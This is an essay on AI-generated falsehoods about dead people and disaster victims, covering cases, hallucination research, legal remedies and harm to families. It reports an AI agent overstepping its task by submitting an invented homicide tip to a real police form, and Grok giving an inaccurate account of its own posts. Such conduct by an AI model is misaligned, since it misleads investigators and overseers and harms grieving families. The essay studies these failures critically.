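# Legal and ethical responsibility for AI falsehoods about the dead and disaster victims

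## What false things do AI systems say about the dead and disaster victims?

AI systems that generate text, images and video sometimes make false claims about the dead and about survivors of disasters or attacks. Chatbots have blamed the victims of a stadium crush for the deaths there, labelled a wounded man's injuries staged, and described a murdered man as alive. Responsibility for such claims is hard to assign, partly because in much of the world nobody can sue over a dead person's reputation.

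Most of these systems use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. When a user types a request, known as a prompt, into a chatbot, the model generates a reply a fragment at a time. This basic procedure does not include checking the reply against a record of what happened, though many products now add a web search.

### The Grok posts of March 2026

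Grok is a chatbot from the American company xAI. It runs inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where anyone can read its replies to users' public posts. In early March 2026, anonymous users began asking it for "vulgar" posts about British football clubs. One asked for a post about Liverpool and its fans, adding "don't forget about Hillsborough and heysel, don't hold back" (JOE, 2026).

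Heysel and Hillsborough were very different disasters. In 1985, 39 people, most of them Juventus supporters, died at the Heysel stadium in Brussels after Liverpool fans charged. The people who died at Hillsborough in Sheffield in 1989 were Liverpool supporters.

Grok's output blamed Liverpool fans for Hillsborough and used derogatory language about the city, according to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. Other prompts produced vulgar posts about the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight Manchester United players, and about Diogo Jota, the Liverpool forward who died in a car crash in July 2025. A user whose account had Celtic branding asked for a similar post about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, and the reply blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox disaster, in which 66 people died in a crush on a stairway at the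 club's ground.

These statements are not all false in the same sense. An insult about dead footballers, however cruel, may assert no fact. Blaming Rangers for the Ibrox disaster has some basis, since a Scottish sheriff who heard a widow's claim for damages in 1974 found the club at fault. But a jury examined the Hillsborough accusation at length and rejected it.

On 15 April 1989, shortly before an FA Cup semi-final at Hillsborough, a large number of supporters entered the ground through exit gates, and a crush followed in the central pens of the Leppings Lane terrace. Police blamed the supporters. The first inquests returned verdicts of accidental death, which the High Court quashed in 2012 after decades of campaigning by the families. New inquests sat at Warrington for more than two years, and in April 2016 the jury found unlawful killing by seven votes to two, according to Liverpool FC's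 *Hillsborough inquests*. To reach that conclusion, the jurors had to be sure that the police commander had breached a duty of care, that the breach caused the deaths, and that it amounted to gross negligence. The jury also found that the supporters' behaviour had not contributed to the disaster, as shown in EachOther's full list of the jury's questions and answers. The Irish Times' *Hillsborough inquest* lists causes that the jury did find, including too few turnstiles for a capacity crowd, a dangerous situation that the police had created there, and failures by commanding officers.

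An inquest does not convict anyone, and in 2019 a criminal jury acquitted the commander of manslaughter. The inquests counted 96 dead, but recent accounts give 97 because a coroner added Andrew Devine, who died in 2021 of injuries from the disaster. Neither fact supports the accusation against the fans. The correct account had been public for almost ten years when Grok generated the old, false one.

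Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Sports Illustrated reported that X took the posts down later the same day, Sunday 8 March. But Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*, dated the next day, reported that some were still visible, as did a BBC story that MyJoyOnline carried. X probably removed the posts in the clubs' complaints first, while replies to other users' prompts stayed up. Sky Sports also saw some requests for "vulgar" comments go unanswered, so xAI may have begun to block certain wordings.

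When users asked Grok about the posts, it said in one reply that it had generated them "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts", and added, "No initiation of harm on my end." This is weak evidence about the cause, because a chatbot's account of its own conduct is also generated text, and it is not a statement by xAI. Grok said in the same reply that the posts were no longer on X, but some were still there.

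Users asked for abuse, but the model added the claim that fans had caused the deaths at Hillsborough. The Liverpool request that JOE printed gave only a subject and a tone.

### Kinds of falsehood

The recorded falsehoods can be sorted into six kinds by where the false content comes from, which is a useful basis because it affects who could have prevented them. A single post can belong to two or three kinds.

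The simplest kind of falsehood is invention, usually called hallucination, in which the model presents a false statement as fact without any source for it. On 14 December 2025 attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A verified video shows Ahmed al Ahmed wresting a gun from one of them. Grok's output described that video as an old viral clip of a man climbing a palm tree, possibly to trim it, according to *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025), an AFP story in The Star. There seems to have been no source for the palm tree. Another reply identified a picture of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage of Hamas and cited CNN and other credible media, so a citation does not guarantee that a source exists for the claim.

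Other falsehoods come from a source that is itself wrong. The accusation against the Hillsborough supporters, for example, is a lie that people told long before chatbots existed. People can also plant new lies for AI systems to pick up, and one possible case followed the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1205*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, reports that a Google AI Overview (the generated summary above Google's search results) allegedly stated that Kirk had been on the "enemies" list of Myrotvorets, a Ukrainian website. The entry describes this as a falsehood that echoed pro-Kremlin narratives, but the echo does not prove that anyone planted the story.

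Chatbots also make false claims about breaking news, because people question them before reliable reports exist. In the hours after the shooting of Kirk at Utah Valley University, Perplexity and Grok reportedly stated that Kirk was alive, treated authentic video as satire, and named an uninvolved Utah Democrat as the suspect. After the Bondi Beach attack, social media users shared a genuine photograph of a survivor with blood on his face and called him a "crisis actor", the conspiracy theorists' term for someone who pretends to be a victim. They then shared a reply from Grok that labelled the photograph "staged" or "fake". The reply seemed to independently confirm a rumour that was already circulating, which is arguably worse than starting one. xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when AFP asked for comment.

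The football posts are mainly solicited falsehoods, which are false or abusive statements that a system produces because a user asked for them. They differ from hallucinations in that giving the model better facts would not necessarily stop them. A model might answer a straight question about Hillsborough correctly and still generate the lie when a user asks for something vulgar.

Falsehoods can also take the form of digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made images, videos or voices of real people. A replica can show a dead person doing or saying things that never happened. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video generator Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr., after King's estate objected to videos that the company itself called disrespectful. Digital replicas can also misrepresent the living. After the Bondi attack, some users circulated an image, made with Google's Nano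 Banana Pro model, in which someone applies red paint to the survivor's face. The image contains no words, but it implies that the blood was fake.

The newest kind of falsehood comes from agents, AI systems that act on websites and other software instead of only answering questions. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes such cases as Claude "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".

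Anthropic says its Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip that no user wanted. This happened during an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but they did not ban submitting forms altogether. One of the pages concerned an unsolved killing and had a tip form. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, notes that the page gave no description of a perpetrator, so the model had invented both the witness and the description.

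The tip did little damage. Police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter had stopped it, rather than any precaution at Anthropic. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic noticed it on 28 September. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October; Anthropic says it was 8 October. Anthropic judged that the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone, and it described the real-world impact of this group of cases as minimal. The police department called the two-month delay unacceptable and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Both can be right, since a false lead in a murder inquiry wastes investigators' time whether or not it was meant to mislead.

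### The parties, and what defamation requires

Seven parties recur in these cases: the dead person, the relatives (the dead person's close family), the survivors who lived through the event, the user who writes the prompt, the developer who trains the model, the deployer who makes it available to the public, and the platform that hosts and spreads its output.

One company can hold several of these roles. With the football posts, xAI was the developer and X was the platform, and Elon Musk owned both. In Philadelphia, Anthropic had trained the model, deployed it on the web and written its instructions, so there was no outside user to share the blame. With the red-paint image from Bondi, the roles were divided. Google developed the tool, someone unknown made the picture with it, and other people spread it.

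Defamation, the main legal remedy for a damaging lie, covers false statements of fact that are communicated to someone else and damage the reputation of an identifiable person. Libel is the written form. A claim fails if any part of that definition is not met. Mere abuse is not a statement of fact, and a chatbot reply read only by its subject has not been communicated to anyone else. A member of a group such as "Liverpool fans" can sue only if the statement points to that member. English law also requires serious harm to reputation, but the defendant must prove that the statement was true. American law is harder on claimants, who must generally prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. If the claimant is a private individual, fault usually means at least carelessness. A public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false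 or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

In England, the United States and most other common-law countries, the dead have no claim for defamation, and their relatives cannot bring one for them. Some other legal systems do protect a dead person's reputation. Disaster survivors have the same rights as any other living person.

Whether anyone has a claim over the incidents above depends on whether the falsehood was about a living person, and has little to do with how bad it was. Saying that the wounded Bondi survivor's injuries were staged accuses an identifiable living person of fraud, so he has at least the basis for a claim, whatever his chances against an AI company. So does the man whom chatbots named as Kirk's killer. But nobody can sue over the harm to Kirk's own reputation from a false statement about his past made after the shooting. A false statement about "the fans" at Hillsborough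 covers both the 97 people who died and the thousands who came home, but only those still living could sue, and they would have to overcome the rule on groups.

### What incident databases can show about frequency

AI systems do make false claims about the dead and disaster victims, but how often they do so is much less clear. Two public databases collect such cases, and both covered the false claims about Kirk. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for them, based on one report by the media watchdog NewsGuard. The entry covers at least four falsehoods and products from three companies. The database also groups similar later cases as "variants" under the first one recorded, so the number of entries will understate the number of events.

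The other database, a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathers news stories automatically and uses AI to write its summaries and explanations. Its entry on Kirk, *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, lists twelve articles. Half of them have nearly the same headline, which suggests that six outlets ran one agency story. The same event therefore counts as one in the first database and twelve in the second, and neither figure measures how many false answers people received.

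The labels also need caution. The AI Incident Database lists Kirk's family, but not Kirk, among those harmed by the false claims about him, which happens to match the common-law view that the dead cannot be defamed. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* refers to "defamation of Diogo Jota", which English law does not recognise, and lists the general public and business as affected groups, but not relatives.

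Researchers can use these databases to establish that a kind of falsehood occurs, and with which products, but not to calculate its rate, because nobody knows how many questions about dead people the same chatbots answered correctly. The databases also depend on someone noticing the falsehood. Grok's replies on X are public, and two large football clubs were ready to complain about them. A false answer in a private chat about an obscure person who died decades ago will probably never reach a journalist, because the user has no reason to doubt it and the person best placed to spot the error is dead. The recorded cases are therefore heavily skewed towards famous names, recent attacks and public posts. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to ask each model a fixed set of questions about dead people and disasters and check the answers against the record.

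## Why do language models make false statements about these people?

Many false statements about obscure dead people probably occur because the model's training text contained little or nothing about the person, so the model generated something plausible instead. Other falsehoods come from a source, such as an old official lie, information about a stranger with the same name, a rumour in the search results or the user's own request. Better training data would help with missing information, but it would do little when a user asks for abuse.

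### How a model answers a question about someone obscure

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word of existing text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. During post-training, developers adjust the base model with example conversations and ratings of its replies, so that it behaves like an assistant.

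Suppose a user asks when a passenger who died in a 1991 train crash was born. The training text contains a vast number of sentences where a date follows "was born on", so the model gives a high probability to some date. Many documents give Albert Einstein's date of birth, and training on them made that date more probable. For the passenger, one local obituary may have made one date slightly more probable, or there may have been no obituary, and the probability then spreads over hundreds of dates. The software still selects one of them. The sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Einstein because the model learned grammar from all of its training text, even though almost none of that text gave the passenger's date of birth.

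In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, it is well established that models fabricate more about a concept the less often it appears in pretraining data. The test also found that models respond to non-existent concepts much as they do to rare ones.

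Post-training could in principle fix this by teaching models to abstain when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing instead. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

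Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini abstained 1% of the time and GPT-5-mini 52%. More than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy. Some newer tests, including Artificial Analysis' 6,000-question *AA-Omniscience*, do penalise wrong answers.

The evidence for the grading argument is indirect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check. The experiment shows that accuracy scores favor answering over abstaining, but not how much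 of the hallucination in a released chatbot comes from those scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading.

### The singleton-rate bound

Kalai and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how often a base model must err about facts that follow no pattern. A birthday is such a fact, since nothing else about a person reveals it. In their simplified setting each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training data contain no errors. With a probability of at least 99%, any base model then satisfies

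$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's responses that are false, when questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data.
- $N$ is the number of training examples, each a question with a response.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. Responses of "I don't know" do not count as answers.
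- $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, and the formula uses the smallest such number. For a day and month of birth it is 364.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Here $\delta$ takes all the responses to which the model assigns a probability above $1/\min_c |E_c|$, and compares how often the model generates them with how often they occur in the distribution behind the training data. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero.

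If training data contained 100 million statements of private individuals' birthdays, and 30 million of them concerned someone whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate would be 0.30. The second term would be 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third about 0.015. If $\delta$ were 0.01, the error rate would be at least 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.27, so the base model would give a false birthday at least 27% of the time.

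The theorem also guarantees that, with these numbers, some calibrated model errs at most about 30% of the time, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve. The lower limit falls to about 17% with one million statements, and with ten thousand it drops below zero and so rules out no error rate.

Facts that appear only once are linked to errors, even though a model could memorise them, because they provide an estimate of the facts that never appeared at all. If 30% of the entries in a large sample appear only once, the next entry has roughly a 30% chance of being new, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, calls this chance the "missing mass" and describes the hallucination rate of a calibrated model as approximately equal to it. An earlier form of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*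 (2023), did not cover prompts or abstention.

The bound applies to base models and to averages, so it does not give the probability that a chatbot will make a false statement about a particular victim. It also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model that always declined to answer would never state a falsehood. Such a model would be badly calibrated, but that is fine for an assistant. Real models can also make more errors than the bound requires, because they sometimes misstate facts that appeared several times in their training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of references to books and articles, which models have often invented even though such references tend to appear in many places.

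### Why disaster victims are rare in training text

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives obituaries "published just once" as an example of one-off facts. Most people who die in a crush, a fire or a shooting were private individuals who hardly anyone had written about before. They enter the written record through a casualty list, a few lines of tribute and perhaps an inquest, and they cannot add to that record or correct it.

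The singleton rate counts individual facts, so even a widely reported victim can have facts that appear only once. Hundreds of outlets may print a victim's name, age and home town from one agency report, while only a local paper mentions her job or where she was standing. Developers also commonly remove duplicate text before training, which may reduce hundreds of copies to a few. The typical case is someone who died in a smaller or older disaster and whose name appears in accounts of that well-documented event but almost nowhere else. The Hillsborough dead are an exception, because long inquests and decades of campaigning produced a large record about them.

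### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer questions about people they have no information on, and researchers have partly traced how. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small open models from Google and Meta about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled each one "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, to look for components that were active for only one of the two groups.

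They found such components and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. When they strengthened the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but refusals across the 100 questions fell only slightly. The effects were generally weaker in the larger models.

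*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When run as a base model, it completed a sentence about an unknown "Michael Batkin" by saying he played pickleball, but when run as an assistant, it apologised and declined to name a sport. The researchers traced the refusal to "can't answer" features (components of the model's internal activity), which are on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal. When the researchers activated those features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

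The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer instead.

Something similar may happen with disaster victims. A very familiar name in the question, such as Hillsborough or Bondi Beach, might be enough to suppress the refusal even if the model has no information about the individual. Neither study tested this, although it would be easy to ask about the same victims with and without the name of the disaster. The mechanism is also only partly understood. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects.

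### Causes other than missing information

The singleton bound assumes error-free training text, so it does not cover a falsehood that appears thousands of times. The Sun printed the police accusation against the Hillsborough fans four days after the disaster, under the headline "The Truth", and the story had 27 years to spread before the 2016 inquest jury rejected it. Pretraining gives more weight to claims that are repeated more often, regardless of what a jury has found, and even articles that reject the accusation have to restate it. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training reduces common misconceptions, and most chatbots probably now answer a plain question about Hillsborough correctly. I expect more errors about disasters where the first official account was false and no later inquiry corrected it.

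Models can also merge two people with the same or similar names. In 2023 Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had generated a summary that combined his career with the conviction of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to levy war against the United States. The work on Gemma suggests how this could happen. Early parts of the network combine the fragments of a name into one internal representation, which later parts use to look up facts. The network can respond to a small difference in spelling, since the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" component. But if two private individuals have identical names, the model can use only the surrounding words to tell them apart.

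*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models were less likely to choose the wrong person when that person was the more famous of two candidates. The study used 2,925 questions about scientists, each with a right and a wrong candidate. A DeepSeek model chose wrongly 35% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 41% of the time otherwise. Every other model setting showed the same pattern. Models also made fewer errors when at least one candidate was very famous, which suggests that confusion is worst between two little-known people.

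A model's training text contains nothing about an event that happened a few hours ago, so the answer depends on a web search, which some chatbots do not run. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers, and one replied "That didn't happen", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The statements that Charlie Kirk was alive could have the same cause, though contradictory early posts would explain them equally well.

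A search can also return false pages. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked a Google Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. This problem is probably worse in the hours after an attack.

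Users can introduce a falsehood without meaning to. Someone who asks why Liverpool fans forced open a gate at Hillsborough is repeating a police lie, since the police ordered the gate to be opened. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) added subtle false premises of this kind to questions about real news. Models that had answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly got only 19–70% of the altered ones right, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. *HalluScore* (2026), an Arabic benchmark, also found that false presuppositions caused errors in every model it covered.

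Hostile requests are different because the user wants the abuse. Post-training rewards a model for doing what users ask, but developers also train it to refuse harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features when they built their tools from pretraining data alone. They suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) then connects these to a general "harmful request" feature that triggers a refusal. If so, the model will not refuse a request that resembles none of the harms in that training. A request for a vulgar joke about a football club may well be one of these, particularly for Grok, which xAI launched in 2023 with the promise of "a rebellious streak".

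The user had not asked Grok to accuse Liverpool fans, and it probably added the accusation because hostile text about the club so often contains it. If so, the old police story and the training to comply both contributed to the result. Digital replicas of the dead also come mainly from compliance, since an image or video generator learns to match a description whether or not the scene happened. The false tip to the Philadelphia police looks more like ordinary hallucination, since the model filled an empty form field with the kind of sentence witnesses write.

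### Measured error rates

No published test in this literature looks specifically at the dead or disaster victims, so the closest figures come from questions about people and facts in general. In the July 2026 test on scientists, the overall error rate works out to about 10% for the GPT model on its high setting, 24% for Claude on its low setting and 37% for DeepSeek on its low setting. Choosing at random between two names would give an error rate of 50%.

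SimpleQA asks for an answer without offering candidates, and many of its questions concern people. The scores that Kalai and colleagues published in April 2026 imply the following results for models at their default settings:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

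Claude had the fewest correct answers but was wrong much less often than GPT-5 or Grok, because it abstained on a third of the questions. The "wrong" column matters most to a dead person's relatives. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The figures also do not describe everyday use, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult.

Older scores show uneven progress. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, hallucination rates rose from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, according to Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026). GPT-4.5, released shortly before o3 and o4-mini, had a rate of 19% in a list compiled by Anand. *FactNet* (2026) tested the even older GPT-4o without search and found errors in 31.7% of its responses about relations between people and organisations.

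The most careful recent test of chatbots on breaking news is by Suzgun and colleagues. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. But each question offered five options, and when the researchers removed them in a smaller test in April, accuracy fell by an average of 16–17%. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none. Given the right source, the models nearly always extracted the right answer.

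Chatbots did much worse in a study that the company Forum AI published in May 2026. It asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reported error rates of 44% on breaking news and 26% on topics that don't go out of date. ChatGPT was the most accurate, at 91.1%, while Claude and Grok scored below 60%, almost the reverse of the order in the BBC test. A long answer leaves many more chances for a mistake than a choice between five options, which may explain the lower scores. It doesn't explain the change in order, so neither test alone is a sound basis for ranking chatbots.

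In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was about to fact-check. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. In one case, Grok and a Gemini model treated a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that the test did not use the ordinary ChatGPT app. Some models corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article, but others repeated the error.

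AI assistants' answers about news seem to have improved. On comparable BBC questions, the share of answers with at least one significant issue fell from 51% in February 2025 to 37% in October. Across all the answers it examined, an October study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found significant issues in 45% and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to ASIS International. The rate of significant issues ranged from 30% for Perplexity to 76% for Gemini (Tech Brew, 2025).

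Accuracy has not improved equally in every language. In the February 2026 test, it was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages, and models answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The BBC is also unusually easy for search tools to find. If only a local Hindi paper reported a victim's death, models are therefore more likely to give false answers about that person than these averages suggest.

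## Who is harmed by a falsehood about a dead person?

A falsehood about a dead person most clearly harms living relatives and friends and, after a disaster, any survivors it also accuses. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether it can harm the person who died. It may also damage the public record, which matters to people who never knew that person.

### Hillsborough families and survivors

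Saying that Liverpool fans caused the deaths at Hillsborough accuses the survivors of killing the people who stood next to them, and suggests to bereaved families that the dead were partly to blame. Ian Byrne, the Labour MP for Liverpool West Derby, was at the match in 1989 and has campaigned on Hillsborough. He said the Grok posts had left him "deeply horrified" and complained that so powerful a platform could "perpetuate lies and smears" that have "real impact", Inside World Football reported. Empire of the Kop's *Liverpool push for offensive AI posts about Hillsborough to be taken down* (2026) reports that he also told The Athletic that technology companies should ensure their systems do not "produce or amplify abuse". His statements describe the kind of harm such posts can do, but they aren't evidence of how many families saw them or how badly they took it.

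The families had spent decades disproving the accusation and had to deal with it again because a stranger asked for a vulgar joke, which helps to explain the reaction. They first faced it on the night of the disaster, when police officers asked relatives who had just identified a body what the dead person had been drinking. The coroner had the blood of all the dead, including children, tested for alcohol. In 2012 the Hillsborough Independent Panel, which had examined the official documents, reported that police had also run criminal record checks on victims whose tests showed any alcohol, to try to damage their reputations.

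### Research on bereaved people

Nobody appears to have published a study of how people react when an AI system makes a false statement about a dead relative. The closest evidence is about newspapers, online abuse and chatbots that imitate dead relatives, and most of it doesn't separate false statements from true but unwelcome ones.

The most relevant study of newspapers, *The experiences of people bereaved by suicide regarding the press reporting* (Gregory, Stevenson and colleagues, 2020), uses fairly old data from a 2010 online survey of staff and students at 37 British universities and colleges. Of the 140 people who had lost someone to suicide and mentioned the press, 92 (66%) described a negative experience and 29 (21%) a positive one. Some of the most upsetting reports misrepresented the dead person's character. One woman wrote that the press "made my brother out to be a nasty person",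 and another respondent said a paper had printed a photograph of the wrong person.

Respondents cared about more than accuracy. One was angry that the press had called her friend's suicide an accident, while another thought it tactful that reports of her friend's suicide said only "sudden death". About half the respondents were not blood relatives of the person who died, and many were friends, but they too had strong views about the coverage. *The experience of sudden loss of a colleague or neighbor* describes similar reactions after a missile brought down flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. One victim's colleague complained that the press was interested only in sensation and blame, although the pictures on the news helped some people grieve.

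The 66% can't be generalised to all bereaved people, because women made up 83% of the respondents, most respondents were students, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to write about them. Gregory and colleagues also point out that some respondents may have wanted journalists to print only favourable accounts, which is more than anyone can reasonably expect.

Media coverage of a death may worsen relatives' grief even when it is accurate. In *Media exposure and prolonged grief*, Kristensen, Dyregrov and colleagues (2016) surveyed 103 parents and siblings of people who died in the 2011 mass shooting on the Norwegian island of Utøya. Eighteen months after the attack, 81 of them scored above the cutoff for probable prolonged grief disorder, in which intense grief persists and disrupts ordinary life. Scores were higher among those who had spent more than four hours a day with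 the coverage during the first month. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether the coverage made their grief worse or the people in the deepest grief watched more of it.

Research on the abuse of survivors covers material closer to what chatbots produce. Science Norway's *Survivors from the Utøya massacre still struggle with trauma* reports that about a third of the young people who survived Utøya have received threats or hate speech, some of it containing accusations about the attack or conspiracy theories. More than a third of the survivors still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress eight and a half years later, though the shooting itself could explain that. In Britain, Cardiff University's *Terror survivors face trolling, abuse and harm on social media* (2025) reports that survivors of terror attacks commonly experience trolling, harassment and malicious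 messages. The campaign group Survivors Against Terror helped produce that research.

An earlier survey by the same group covered 116 survivors. According to Julian in *Reporting on terror attacks*, 59% had experienced what they considered media intrusion, and 55% reported positive experiences with the media. These figures don't apply well to AI, because intrusion largely means reporters approaching people who don't want to talk, which a chatbot doesn't do.

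Social media is a better comparison, since anyone can post a theory about a death and the family can read it. A participant in *Suicide Exposure in a Polymediated Age* described people posting incorrect claims, conspiracy theories and views on "who to blame". A mother in the same study said that people who aired their opinions about her dead son "don't know the effect it can have".

Some people also act on the falsehoods they believe. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, conspiracy theorists claimed that the attack was a hoax and that the grieving parents were actors. In 2017 a court jailed a woman for threatening Lenny Pozner, whose six-year-old son Noah had died there. Survivors of the Manchester Arena bombing and relatives of Sandy Hook victims have since sued people who claimed the attacks were hoaxes. A chatbot reply that describes a survivor's wounds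 as "staged" could encourage similar threats, even if the survivor never reads it.

The only research here on AI output about the dead concerns griefbots, chatbots that people set up to imitate someone they have lost. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied 26 people who had used one for at least a month. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a participant who showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. Unsure whether she had forgotten this, she asked, "did the agent invent it?" The story was affectionate and damaged nobody's reputation, but it made her less sure of her own past. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this kind of harm "mnemonic distortion" in a paper of November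 2026.

Other mourners may not mind inaccuracies. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) describes a small study suggesting that emotional fit matters more than perfect accuracy in making a griefbot feel real. But griefbot users choose to talk to the bot, and they usually know the dead person well enough to catch some mistakes. Neither is true of a family that comes across a stranger's screenshot accusing their father of causing a disaster. To measure the harm to such families, researchers would need to interview them after an incident like the Grok posts and compare those who saw the output with those who didn't.

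### Can anyone harm the dead?

Suppose an airliner crashes in 1996 because a control cable snaps. The captain dies with her passengers, and investigators conclude that she did everything possible to save them. Thirty years later, a chatbot tells users that she was drunk. Her daughter would be distressed to read this, but the philosophical question is whether the captain herself is also wronged.

The example resembles a real case. In 1994 a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Two senior officers found the pilots grossly negligent, although the rules allowed that finding only where there was no doubt whatsoever. The pilots' families campaigned until 2011, when a review led by a retired judge, Lord Philip, recommended setting the finding aside and the government apologised. The review concluded that the evidence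 had never justified blaming the pilots, but it did not establish what had caused the crash.

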